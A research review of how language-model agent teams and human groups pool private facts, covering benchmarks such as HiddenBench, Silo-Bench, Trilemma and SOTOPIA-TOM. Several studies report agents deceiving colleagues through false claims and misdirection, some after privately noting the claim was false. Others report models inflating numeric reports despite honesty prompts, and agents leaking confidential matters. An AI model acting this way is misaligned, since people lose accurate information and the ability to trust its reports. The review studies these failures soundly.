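| 4 | 58 | 7.2% | 32.1% |
| 5 | 5 | 11.6% | 18.0% |
| 6 | 5 | 8.7% | 28.3% |
| 7 | 5 | 1.7% | 2.3% |

The results for five, six and seven agents come from five tasks each, and groups of six did better than groups of five. Larger groups also have more private facts to collect. If each agent states its fact with probability 0.7, an agent hears everything it lacks 49% of the time in a group of three, but 12% of the time in a group of seven. Success could therefore fall this steeply even if agents in large groups were as forthcoming as those in small groups.

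### Forcing the facts into the open

To find out whether agents fail to disclose facts or fail to use them, Li and colleagues added each agent's complete list of facts to its first message. In a separate test, they added an agent that summarised the discussion after each round. Both tests used the three handwritten tasks and 15 drawn at random.

| | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
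| With a summarising agent | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| With forced disclosure | 92.6% | 98.2% |

A summary of the discussion helped GPT-4.1 much less than forced disclosure did. Since a summary can only repeat what somebody has said, this suggests that the decisive facts were often missing from the discussion. The transcripts also fit Li and colleagues' view that teams have trouble finding the missing facts, not combining them. Agents in the better teams said that a colleague's point was new to them and asked for more, while agents in weaker teams quickly agreed on the popular option.

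GPT-4.1's high score under forced disclosure is partly due to the filter, since most of the tasks were included only if GPT-4.1 could solve them with all the facts. Gemini-2.5-Flash was not used to select the tasks, so its 98.2% is better evidence. Besides supplying missing facts, forced disclosure prevents misquotation and shows which facts are private, since those appear on only one of the four complete lists.

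The scores for ordinary discussion in this test are strangely low. GPT-4.1's 23.3% on the three handwritten tasks would alone give it 3.9% on the set of 18, so to score 3.7% it must have failed essentially all of the other 15. Yet its results by group size work out to about 34% across the whole benchmark. Either the random draw was very unlucky or the discussions ran under different conditions. The scores with forced disclosure are therefore more trustworthy than the size of the improvement over ordinary discussion.

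### Agents that know their data are incomplete

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *SILO-BENCH*, arguing that agents exchange information readily but can't combine it into a correct answer.

Silo-Bench has 30 computing tasks, with the data divided equally among 2 to 100 agents. In the ten easiest, agents combine simple results from everyone, such as each agent's largest number. In the next ten, an agent mainly needs results from its neighbours, for example to continue a running total. In the hardest ten, such as sorting one long list, any agent's data can affect any part of the answer. Agents communicate by direct message, broadcast or shared files for up to 100 rounds, and decide what to send. Their prompt states that no single agent has enough information.

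Averaged over all tasks and team sizes, 36.9% of agents running DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the right answer, compared with 16.9% of those running GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2% of those running Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. DeepSeek's score fell as teams grew, as the table shows.

| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2 agents | 10 agents | 50 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combine simple results | 85.0% | 68.7% | 38.1% | 40.6% |
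| Coordinate with neighbours | 61.7% | 28.3% | 17.4% | 14.3% |
| Reorganise all the data | 36.2% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |

Larger teams also receive more data, which makes the task harder even for an agent working alone. A single GPT-OSS agent solved 80% of the hardest tasks when given all the data of a two-agent team, but 10% when given that of a 100-agent team. With the data of a 50-agent team it solved 26.7%, but teams of 50 agents solved none.

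Liu and colleagues report conflicting results for GPT-OSS, so it is uncertain how much dividing the data between just two agents lowers their success rate. A single agent with the same data averages 89%. Pairs average 34.4% in one table, but in another their scores on the three groups of tasks average about 62%. The relative drop is therefore either about 60% or about 30%.

### Did the information arrive?

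On the easiest tasks, DeepSeek earned 88.0% partial credit but gave exactly correct answers only 62.0% of the time. Liu and colleagues infer, partly from these scores, that the agents together had nearly all the information they needed but made mistakes when combining it.

The inference doesn't follow, because partial credit on these tasks is the share of agents whose answer is close enough to the right one. Suppose 100 agents each hold ten random numbers between 0 and 1,000, and must find the largest number held by the team. On average, it will be about 999. An agent that has heard from only half the team will find a maximum of about 998, which is nearly right.

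Partial credit on the hardest tasks is equally ambiguous. For sorting, it depends on how much of the full list appears in the right order. In a team of 50, an agent that sorts its own numbers and those of three other agents has 8% of the list. Liu and colleagues report partial credit of 8% to 16% for large teams on the hardest tasks, which agents could earn even if most of the data never reached them.

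The message logs are better evidence. Liu and colleagues classified about 300 runs, and roughly half succeeded. One run can have several problems.

| Problem | Share of all runs |
|---|---|
| An agent answered before hearing from enough colleagues | 37.2% |
| Agents submitted different answers | 29.9% |
| An agent had all the data it needed but calculated wrongly | 28.6% |

In the logs, agents sometimes miscalculated even with complete data. In one run, an agent submitted 619 when the answer was 620. But the most common problem was that agents stopped collecting data too early. In a team of 100, one agent answered after contacting only 28 others. Silo-Bench shows that agents fail at both gathering and combining information, so it doesn't support the claim that combining is the only bottleneck.

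DeepSeek's scores on individual tasks fit this mixed picture. It averaged 93.3% on finding the largest number and 100% on finding the majority vote, where part of the data is often enough. It averaged 6.1% on a checksum, which a single missing number can change completely. But a checksum is also easier to miscalculate, so the scores alone can't separate the effect of missing numbers from that of calculation errors.

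### Why the diagnoses differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what the two benchmarks ask of an agent.

| | HiddenBench | Silo-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent know others hold different facts? | It isn't told | Its prompt says no agent has enough |
| Which of its facts matter? | It has to judge | All its data may matter |
| What do the shared facts suggest? | A wrong option | Nothing, because the data are divided |
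| What remains after disclosure? | Ruling out options | An exact calculation |
| Can one agent solve it with all the facts? | Usually, because of the filter | Often not, when there is much data |

The facts in HiddenBench tasks are easy to combine, but getting agents to disclose them is hard. Silo-Bench tasks make the need to disclose obvious but require long, exact calculations. Both benchmarks' explanations of why teams fail can be right for their own tasks, but neither establishes where a team doing ordinary work would fail. A team reviewing a contract, for example, might have to notice an unusual clause and also calculate what it costs.

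Agents can know that their colleagues hold different facts and still fail to solve a hidden profile. GPT-4.1 agents who were told this chose correctly only 36.7% of the time. They had to decide which of their facts mattered, and the shared facts pointed to the wrong option.

### Sharing the facts that fit

Agents can still go wrong when they know which facts are private and have very little to calculate. Mansuri and colleagues had five agents act as a hiring panel choosing between two candidates. They instructed each agent to count the positive findings for each candidate, and marked the findings that only that agent held.

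In the version where nobody starts with enough evidence, the shared briefing contains three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. Each agent also has one private finding for the weaker candidate and two for the stronger. Each agent therefore sees four findings for the weaker candidate and three for the stronger, although the combined findings favour the stronger one by eleven to eight.

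Each agent may post one private finding per round. If all five agents first post the finding that supports their current choice, each counts eight findings to three in favor of the weaker candidate. If they all first post one that contradicts their choice, each counts seven to four in favor of the stronger candidate. The disclosure rate is one third in both cases.

Models that reason before answering tended to share facts that supported their own choice, much as people give more weight to facts that fit their first preference. GPT-4o-mini, an older model that doesn't reason first, more often helped its teams share enough evidence, but they less often drew the right conclusion from it. Overall, it still gained more from discussion than the reasoning models did.

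Mansuri and colleagues explain when a correct minority can win with a simple model of opinions. Suppose nearly everyone is wrong, and an agent with the right answer sees a wrong majority. With probability c it publicly states the majority's answer, and if it does, it adopts that answer privately with probability a. When agents voice their disagreement instead, corrections outnumber new errors at a net rate γ. In each round the correct minority is multiplied by

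1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

The minority grows only if c, the fraction of the time agents go along with the majority, is below γ/(γ + a). With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, this threshold is about 0.55. At these values, the minority grows by 16% per round if agents go along with the majority 40% of the time, and shrinks by 17% per round if they do so 70% of the time.

Across nine models, several from 2026, teams gained less from discussion the further c was above their threshold. This pattern held on the hiring task, HiddenBench and a set of medical diagnoses, but was unclear on questions that required combining documents. Reasoning models went along with the majority less often than GPT-4o-mini, but they stayed above the threshold because their private answers usually changed too when they did go along. Turning reasoning off, or to its lowest setting, increased the gain from discussion in all six models tested.

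An experiment with four models suggests that hidden disagreement is only part of the problem. When Mansuri and colleagues replaced each agent's public answer with the majority's answer, the gain from discussion nearly disappeared. When they instead made each agent's private answer public, only GPT-4o-mini improved. The other three models' public answers already matched their private ones.

In most of the rounds that counted as withholding, the reasoning models privately agreed with the majority's wrong answer, which the disclosed facts also supported, so they weren't hiding a correct opinion. The model of opinions leaves out facts, and it underestimates how often a team recovers from a wrong majority. Mansuri and colleagues found that such recoveries happened when private clues reached the group.

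### Failures in running systems

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) catalogues 14 types of failure in working multi-agent systems, rather than in tasks built to test pooling. It groups them under system design, coordination between agents, and checking and ending the work. The coordination failures include withholding useful findings, going ahead without asking for clarification, and ignoring another agent's input.

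Chen and colleagues used the catalogue to label conversations from three small models on HiddenBench and two other tasks. Before any extra training, the models showed these failures, among others:

| Failure | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Repeating steps | 85.1% |
| Missing or incomplete checking | 51.3% |
| Going ahead without clarification | 36.4% |
| Ignoring other agents' input | 26.3% |
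| Withholding information | 18.5% |

Agents in these teams seem to withhold private facts fairly rarely, but withholding is probably undercounted because transcripts don't show the facts that agents leave out. Chen and colleagues tested three models on HiddenBench and counted matching words to estimate how many of its private facts each model stated. By this measure, Gemma-3-4B stated only 9.9%.

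### Newer models and higher scores

Most of the models that Li and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, and later models may do better. Babu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, on HiddenBench with agents speaking in a fixed order. Its teams chose correctly 7.7% of the time before discussion and 43.1% after, while single agents with all the facts chose correctly 95.4% of the time. Teams of the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 38.4% after discussion, compared with 90.7% for single agents with all the facts. With both models, discussion achieved less than half of the possible gain.

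Some later papers report far higher scores for much smaller models. The table compares two Qwen3 models on HiddenBench.

| Conditions | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed speaking order (Babu and colleagues) | 9.7% | 14.9% |
| All the facts, no discussion (Babu and colleagues) | 36.9% | 63.1% |
| A controller chooses who speaks and what to ask for (Babu and colleagues) | 73–84% | 87–91% |
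| Before extra training (Chen and colleagues) | 64.6% | 64.2% |

Teams with a controller probably score high because the controller can ask an agent for a relevant fact that nobody has mentioned. The agent then learns that such facts exist and has a reason to state one. Mansuri and colleagues also made disclosure easier when they ran HiddenBench. They told agents in the prompt that each held a private piece of information, and asked them every round which private finding to post. The software then showed that finding to the others, so an agent couldn't garble it. Teams gained a lot from discussion under these conditions.

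The scores that Chen and colleagues report for untrained models are harder to explain. Their Qwen3-4B teams did much better with the facts divided among members than Babu and colleagues' single agents did with all the facts. Better disclosure alone shouldn't produce that result, so the models were probably also reasoning better about the facts they had. Qwen3 models can run with or without written reasoning before they answer, which may be the cause. Scoring whole teams instead of individual members can't explain the gap, since the two methods differ by less than three percentage points for both models under the fixed speaking order.

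The measured disclosure rates don't explain the accuracy scores either. By Chen and colleagues' count, Qwen3-8B stated 68.5% of its private facts and Qwen3-4B only 24.5%, yet the two were almost equally accurate. At Qwen3-4B's rate, an agent in a four-member team would hear all three facts it lacks less than 2% of the time, so it would rarely have what it needed if every private fact were necessary. Either the count missed many paraphrases or agents could often find the answer without all the facts.

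Silo-Bench has a similar gap to HiddenBench. Chen and colleagues report 63.5% for Qwen3-8B, while Liu and colleagues report 8.2% for the much larger Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. Readers therefore can't use scores from different papers to rank models on either benchmark unless the team sizes, prompts and reasoning settings match.

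## What do agents reveal when their goals differ or a fact is confidential?

Agents in HiddenBench and Silo-Bench share the goal of finding the right answer and have no information to keep confidential. In ordinary use, agents may represent people with different goals, or have information they shouldn't pass on.

Conflicting goals did little to stop language models from revealing private information in a study by Hasani Balyani and colleagues. Eight models played the official who knows the right budget. Each received a number between 0 and 1, its bias and its payoff rule, and sent one message. Four of the models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, reason in writing before they answer, while the other four, including GPT-4o, do not. The study collected 39,569 messages.

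| Bias | Normalised mutual information, models | Same, most informative equilibrium | Receiver's loss, models | Same, equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | below 0.0001 | 0.0033 |
| 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.33 | below 0.0001 | 0.0132 |
| 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.0011 | 0.0263 |
| 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.0019 | 0.0352 |

The information scores leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its answers. The receiver's losses for the models are rough estimates, calculated by subtracting b² from the sender's median loss.

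The models mostly reported the true number plus their bias, so their messages were informative but untruthful. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. This figure covers three versions of the prompt, including one that stressed accuracy and honesty, so models inflated their reports even when asked to be honest.

People who reason one step ahead exaggerate in the same way. This works on a receiver who takes the number literally, but it doesn't help the sender if the receiver knows the bias and subtracts it.

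The information score falls as the bias grows, which the theory predicts, but the scale may exaggerate the decline. With 20 bins, making every estimate just 0.01 too high would move a fifth of them into the next bin and lower the score to about 0.83.

### Why the models weren't vaguer

Some of the models could produce the intervals the theory predicts, but only when the prompt stated how many there should be. With that number given, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so in 20% to 64%. The four models that don't reason before answering almost never named a correct interval.

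The models may have recalled the equilibrium formula instead of working it out, because it is standard and probably appears in their training data. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore asked the models for two more intervals than any equilibrium allows. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the request in 9% to 35% of its messages and gave an interval from the true equilibrium instead. GPT-5.5 did this at most 2% of the time, and otherwise tended to use labels such as "Interval 9".

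Even a model that could identify the equilibrium had no reason to use it here, because the statistical decoder that stood in for the receiver had learned to undo the exaggeration. With a bias of 0.04, the sender's loss is 0.0016 under complete disclosure to this decoder and 0.0148 with the four equilibrium intervals. Telling the models how many intervals to use increased their own loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. The experiment therefore can't show whether the models would become vague if vagueness reduced their loss.

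The study is also a preprint, and it tested only single messages. The models got no feedback on what the receiver did, so they couldn't learn that she discounted their claims. A real receiver might believe the inflated number, or subtract too much from it.

### Senders that learn from rewards

Senders that learn only from payoffs behave quite differently. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) trained pairs of simple programs by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn more. The sender saw one of six states, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and sent one of six messages that had no meaning at the start. The receiver then chose one of eleven actions. Each pair typically played nearly a million rounds before its behaviour settled, and Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 pairs at each of 101 levels of bias.

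Most pairs settled into an equilibrium, and their messages carried less information as the bias grew. At intermediate biases, the messages conveyed as much information as in the most informative equilibrium or the next most informative one. Condorelli and Furlan consider this a good match for human behaviour because, they say, people slightly under-communicate. They cite an experiment by Cai and Wang for this, but Cai and Wang reported over-communication.

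These results are hard to compare directly with those for language models. With only six states, even the smallest lie can overshoot what the sender wants, so complete disclosure is an equilibrium at three of the four positive biases that Hasani Balyani and colleagues used. The theory rules out complete disclosure in both games only at a bias of 0.12.

The outcome also depends on how fast the receiver adapts. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) trained only the sender, while the receiver always knows the sender's current habits and chooses the best response to them. They prove that the sender then never settles on a stable way of communicating if its interests differ from the receiver's.

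In the simulations, the sender used one message for all states above some threshold and nearly a separate message for each state below it. In each of these lower states, the sender gains by using the message for the next state up, so the meanings keep shifting. Since the receiver keeps up with the changes, she still learns a lot, and both do better than in the best equilibrium.

Learning by trial and error can also make communication between parties with a common goal less exact. Suppose a sender normally reports the right budget but tries a random figure 10% of the time. A receiver who hears 100 must allow for the chance that it was random, so she sets the budget at 95. A sender who knows the right budget is 95 then does best to say 100. The loss is small in Calvano and colleagues' main example, where any stable outcome achieves at least 98% of the possible gain from communication.

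The contrast suggests that language models may be so informative because of how they learned to communicate. In their training text, numbers are usually meant literally, and nobody had trained these models on the payoffs of this game. Training a model to influence a receiver could make it reveal less, as it did in Condorelli and Furlan's simulations, or make it exaggerate in ways an attentive receiver can interpret, as in Calvano and colleagues' model. Neither result shows what would happen to a language model, since the senders in both studies are small tables of estimated payoffs.

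Nobody seems to have published a test of the Crawford-Sobel game in which language models play both roles. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), pairs of small models played ten rounds of other games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, with or without exchanging a sentence before each move. Agents changed their move from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Most of that drop came from two of the four models, which had changed their move almost every round without messages.

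Messages also raised average payoffs in all four games. But both players already knew all the payoffs, so they had no private facts to reveal or conceal and could only use messages to announce their intentions.

### A secret that colleagues keep asking about

*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) includes a scenario in which agents with private facts deal with live colleagues. Four employees of a simulated company let personal agents divide up their work on Slack, a workplace messaging service. One task pairs a data scientist with Bob, an engineer, and the other pairs a data scientist with Dan, a product manager. Alice and Carol are the only data scientists available, so one of them has to work with Bob.

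Both refuse to, because he has repeatedly harassed them. Each has told colleagues outside the team about the harassment and asked them to keep it private, but neither has told the other. Their agents can read these conversations but have been instructed only to handle the planning. Dan's agent chairs the discussion and asks anyone who turns down a task for "the actual obstacle".

An agent that wants Dan's task for its user can disclose the real reason, deceive the others, refuse to explain, or give in and accept the task with Bob. Taraz and colleagues ran each of seven open-weight models ten times at each of three levels of confidentiality instruction. Every run included Alice's and Carol's agents, for a total of 140 agents per level.

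| Confidentiality instruction | Disclosed the wish to avoid Bob | Made a false claim | Only misdirected | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 21% | 38% | 38% |
| Don't reveal or hint at private matters | 29% | 29% | 47% | 20% |
| Strong and specific | 1% | 28% | 41% | 21% |

A false claim contradicts something the agent has read. Misdirection uses only true statements but gives another reason in place of the real one. For example, an agent might present Alice's poor preparation for Dan's task as a chance for her to learn. The last three columns cover agents that tried to avoid Bob. At the middle level, all but five agents did.

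The first confidentiality instruction cut disclosure by 42 percentage points and raised deception of either kind from 59% to 76%. The stricter instruction nearly eliminated disclosure without raising deception further. About a fifth of the agents kept the secret without deceiving anyone, mostly by declining to explain.

Agents seldom got the work assigned through deception. At the middle level, only 16 of 70 runs ended with both tasks staffed. Both agents wanted Dan's task in 65 runs, and 54 of those ended in deadlock. Even full disclosure would not have removed this conflict, because Alice and Carol could not both avoid Bob.

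Of the 41 agents that made false claims at the middle level, 20 first acknowledged in their private reasoning that the claim was false, and 18 of those then talked themselves out of the doubt. In a separate test with five models, about 30 in 100 agents made false claims with or without an instruction never to lie on Alice's behalf.

Agents also disclosed more than they seemed to realise. One typical message was "the pairing on that ticket is a hard constraint for me", and anyone who knew that the task required Bob could tell whom the agent meant. Before posting, agents tended to check whether they had named Bob or an incident, but not what readers could infer. Most disclosures went to a channel that Bob reads.

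A model's honesty depended on the situation. GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed-weight model that Taraz and colleagues tested separately, deceived nobody in 11 of 20 cases. They then gave Alice's agent an excuse for avoiding Bob, a movable appointment at the only time he could meet. GPT-5.6 Sol presented the appointment as fixed in 8 of 10 runs. Kimi-K3 deceived in every case in the main experiment but seldom used the excuse. When Alice did not want to avoid Bob, her agent usually offered to move the appointment.

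All these rates come from one scenario, designed so that no choice satisfies every demand. The two agents in a run also influence each other, so 140 agents provide less evidence than 140 independent cases. The experiment shows that many models will deceive without being told to, but not how often they would do so in an ordinary office.

### Sharing more and leaking less

YS and colleagues report disclosure alignment between 0.44 and 0.78 in SOTOPIA-TOM's workplace scenarios, across six models and four prompting methods. Even an agent that says nothing can score 0.5 on this measure.

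Two of the prompting methods make an agent think about what its colleagues know and want. One has the agent analyse its colleagues from scratch before each message, and the other has it keep a running record of them.

| | Disclosure alignment | Efficiency | Serious leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ordinary prompt | 0.44 | 0.16 | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o, fresh analysis | 0.52 | 0.35 | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o, running record | 0.54 | 0.45 | 2.7% |
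| Llama-4-Maverick, ordinary prompt | 0.61 | 0.69 | 24.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick, fresh analysis | 0.67 | 0.73 | 6.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick, running record | 0.65 | 0.79 | 8.6% |

YS and colleagues conclude that agents can share more useful information while leaking less. Disclosure alignment alone is weak evidence for this, because an agent raises its score just by no longer leaking a secret. Efficiency is better evidence, since it rises only if agents get the facts they need sooner, and it rose in every case in the table. There were exceptions outside the table. For example, when DeepSeek-R1 followed a step-by-step privacy check, its disclosure score rose slightly, but its leak rate also rose, from 1.5% to 5.1%.

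Thinking about colleagues seems to help beyond the benefit of keeping notes. When GPT-4o instead kept a similar record of its own plans, its disclosure score was 0.47 and its leak rate was 7.1%.

Agents were much worse at asking for information, with inquiry alignment between 0.13 and 0.32. In 79.8% of the failures the agent never asked, and in the rest it asked the wrong colleague or used the wrong channel. But some of the missing questions may have been unnecessary, because facts that colleagues volunteer don't count toward the inquiry score. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5 scored 0.22 for inquiry but 0.98 for efficiency, so its agents usually received at least half of what they needed almost immediately. GPT-4o scored low on both measures, which is better evidence of a real failure to ask.

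Conversations averaged about 18 rounds, but agents got nearly all their information in the first four. They seldom returned to unanswered questions.

### Giving a secret away by explaining

Agents say too much in games that require secrecy. In *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), ten models played 22 social games, including Chameleon, in which every player except the Chameleon is a Citizen and knows a secret word. Each Citizen gives a clue that should show the others it knows the word without giving the word away. The players then discuss whom they suspect.

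Five of the ten models gave the secret word itself as their clue. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never did, but their Citizens named the word during the discussion in 70% and 96% of games. In one game where the word was *rugby*, a Citizen defended the clues, which included *scrum* and *tackle*, by saying that they all pointed to rugby. When someone had said the word, a caught Chameleon guessed it in 63% of games, compared with 15% when nobody had.

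Part of the explanation is that any Citizen can give the word away. If each of four Citizens names it with probability 0.26, at least one names it in 70% of games. The design may also have encouraged leaks, because the prompt included no warning that the Chameleon could read the Citizens' messages, although the rules listed it among the players in the discussion.

In both Chameleon and the Slack scenario, agents often gave away a secret while justifying themselves. Asking colleagues for their reasons is a natural way to bring out private facts in a hidden profile, but it can cause a leak when those facts are confidential.

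### When withholding is justified

A simple disclosure rate counts it as a failure when an agent doesn't mention the fire in the evacuation problem, and also when Alice's agent doesn't mention the harassment. Taraz and colleagues separate such cases using *contextual integrity*, the idea that information should go only where allowed by the norms under which it was shared. Alice spoke in confidence, so her agent shouldn't post her reason where Bob can read it. No such norm protects the information about the fire, and withholding it only harms the team.

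YS and colleagues avoid most disputes about these norms by writing them into each agent's briefing. Real conversations are often less clear. Alice told a colleague in private about her problems with Bob, and also mentioned that she was unprepared for Dan's task. The colleague advised her to tell the team she was unprepared, and Alice said she might. The team could use that fact to assign the work, but Taraz and colleagues treat it as confidential because she hadn't decided whether to share it.

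Agents disclosed her lack of preparation in 25% of cases when they had no confidentiality instruction and in 12% when they had the moderate one. So a general instruction to protect private matters can also keep agents from sharing facts that their team needs.

How an agent withholds a fact matters too. If Alice's agent says that it has a reason it cannot give, the others know they are missing something and can allow for it. If it instead claims that Dan's task suits her best, they may plan her later work around a false belief. X has neither excuse for its silence about b2, since it owes nobody secrecy and Y and Z don't know that it is withholding anything.

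An agent can reveal a secret by openly refusing to answer. If Alice's agent explains its choices except when a task involves Bob, its refusal suggests that the secret concerns him, much as a seller's silence about a product suggests poor quality. To protect Alice's secret, the agent would also have to refuse to explain some choices even when it has nothing to hide.

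## What gets private facts said and used?

When a team has no secrets to protect, it benefits if its members state every relevant private fact and weigh each one properly. Researchers have tried to encourage this by changing what members believe about the task, what they must say in each turn and, for language models, their training. Some remedies get more facts stated and others change how listeners use them, but more disclosure has not always led to better decisions.

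### Telling people what the task is and who knows what

In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (1992), Stasser and Stewart gave groups of three or six students the clues to a murder. They told some groups that the clues were sufficient to identify the culprit, and others that the clues might not be, so they would have to judge which suspect was most likely. When members held the critical clues privately, about two thirds of the groups that expected a definite answer named the right suspect, compared with about a third of the others.

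A group that expects the clues to determine the answer has a reason to keep asking when they don't yet point to one, while a group that is only forming a judgement can stop once everybody agrees. This explanation fits Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch's finding that groups share more information on tasks with a demonstrably correct answer.

This remedy doesn't suit every task, since nobody can honestly tell a hiring committee that its files prove who is best. People can also miss a provable answer. Li and colleagues paid participants to solve problems by elimination, but they were right only 38.5% of the time after discussion.

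Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum (1995), in *Expert Roles and Information Exchange during Discussion*, gave each member of a three-person group extra clues about a different suspect. Telling members privately that they would know more about one suspect had little effect. Groups discussed more of the private clues and reached more correct answers when the whole group was told who knew more about which suspect.

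A member who is told privately that she is the expert on a topic knows what to contribute, but the others don't know to ask her. If her expertise is announced to the whole group, they know whom to ask and can notice when she says nothing, just as hospital staff can notice a pharmacist's silence if they know she checks every prescription. The announcement may also make the private facts she shares more believable, since a recognised expert needs less confirmation from others.

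Written records help with both memory and judgement. In a study by Lightle and colleagues, groups did far better when members could keep their information sheets. *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content* reports that people who listed and structured all the information about the options were more likely to detect the best and worst ones. That study measured individual decisions, so it is evidence about how people use facts, not whether they disclose them.

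### Real and assigned disagreement

Hidden profiles are hardest for groups that agree from the start. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) had 135 groups of three choose among four job candidates. Groups whose members all initially preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups whose members disagreed succeeded significantly more often, even if nobody had initially preferred the right candidate, and they did better still if somebody had.

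When nobody starts with the right candidate, the benefit can't come from one well-informed member persuading the rest. Suppose X prefers candidate B, Y prefers C, and D is the best. To defend their choices, X mentions weaknesses of C and Y mentions weaknesses of B, and those weaknesses together may leave D ahead. Klocke (2007) notes in *Decision Making in Small Groups* that the groups in this experiment that introduced and repeated more information were more likely to find the right candidate. Klocke adds that members must perceive and understand a fact before they can use it.

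Disagreement doesn't always help. Stasser and Titus's divided groups did no better than their united ones, perhaps because members had forgotten the facts that would have resolved the disagreement.

A chairperson can't create real disagreement on demand, but can appoint a *devil's advocate*, who must argue against the favoured option. *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) compared real disagreement with the use of a devil's advocate among 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Real disagreement did more to stop groups from seeking mainly information that supported their favoured option. The experiment measured which information groups looked for, so it doesn't show how often a devil's advocate would help solve a hidden profile.

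Groups can also learn to welcome criticism. In *Quality of Decision Making and Group Norms*, Postmes, Spears and Cihangir (2001) gave groups a task that encouraged either consensus or critical thought, then had them make a decision with information divided among the members. Only the critical norm improved decisions, and it had no effect on people who decided alone. Groups with a consensus norm valued shared information more highly, and the value members placed on information predicted their choices. The norm therefore seems to have changed how groups used private facts.

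Getting members to share more private facts isn't enough to improve a group's decision if they still judge each fact by whether it fits their first choice. Faulmüller and colleagues describe a 2006 procedure that kept members from combining their preferences too early. It led groups to share more facts but not to make better decisions, perhaps because members were still judging the facts this way.

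### Facts first, votes later

Li and colleagues tested a short discussion protocol for language-model agents that addresses both silence and early agreement. In each of two exchange rounds, every agent states one or two relevant facts and gives one reason why the leading option might be wrong. In a final pass, each agent summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, then votes. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs. Four agents worked on each of 18 HiddenBench tasks five times.

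| | Ordinary discussion | Exchange, then decide | Forced disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.7% | 80.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 17.3% | 72.7% | 98.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 4.3% | 74.3% | not reported |

The scores under the protocol are more informative than the size of the improvement, because the scores for ordinary discussion are suspiciously low. With the protocol, GPT-4.1 reached 86% of the accuracy it had under forced disclosure, and Gemini-2.5-Flash reached 74%.

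The protocol may work because it asks agents for a reason against the leading option. In the evacuation problem, each agent holds eight facts, one of them private. An agent that gave two facts and a reason based on a third in each of the two rounds would state at most six of the eight. If it picked six at random, it would state its private fact 75% of the time, and a listener would hear all three facts it lacked only 42% of the time. Scores near 75% or 80% suggest that agents chose more selectively, if most tasks need every private fact.

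Private facts are a natural source of objections because the shared facts favor the wrong option. But Li and colleagues tested the protocol only as a whole, so they can't say how much of the improvement came from the objections, the required facts or the final summary.

#### Agents told to disagree

Li and colleagues also instructed some agents in groups of four to take an adversarial, dissenting stance. The effects varied widely across models.

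| Correct after discussion | No dissenters | One | Two | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23.3% | 49.2% | 34.2% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 33.3% | 36.1% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 27.8% | 36.1% | 25.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 88.9% | 30.6% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

These results apparently come from only three tasks, so small differences mean little, but the drop in accuracy for Gemini-2.5-Flash is too large to ignore. If the one dissenter had always answered wrongly without affecting the others, accuracy would have dropped from 88.9% to about 67%. It fell to 30.6%, which means that at most 41% of the other three agents' answers were right. The dissenter must have drawn the others away from the right option or kept them from reaching it.

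Telling an agent to disagree gives it no new facts. The agent attacks the leading option whether that option is right or wrong, which helps a team that would settle too early on the wrong answer and harms one that would have found the right one. It resembles a devil's advocate more than a colleague who really prefers another option.

Hostility can also prevent a decision. When Li and colleagues told GPT-4.1 agents to be very conflictual, 25.8% of individual answers were correct after discussion, but no group reached a correct majority.

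### A program that runs the discussion

Babu and colleagues built Consilience, in which a separate *controller* decides during the discussion what the team needs next. The controller asks one agent at a time for a particular kind of contribution, but doesn't answer the question or supply evidence itself.

The loop begins with *belief reports*, in which each agent gives the program a probability for each option, based on its own facts and the messages so far. The program averages these probabilities and measures the team's uncertainty and disagreement. It also estimates how much new evidence the last message contained, how repetitive that message was and how long the transcript is. Early in the discussion, the program gives an additional warning if the average probability of one option exceeds 70% but the last message added little evidence.

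The program combines these measures into a single score, in which lower is better. The controller then proposes one of four interventions:

- Challenge the leading option.
- Ask an agent with a different view to explain it.
- Ask for a new fact that bears on the decision.
- Ask an agent that has said little for evidence.

One version of the controller follows fixed rules, such as challenging the leading option when the team is confident but recent evidence is weak. Another uses a small neural network to predict how much each intervention would improve the score. Two others use a language model, one of which can also end the discussion.

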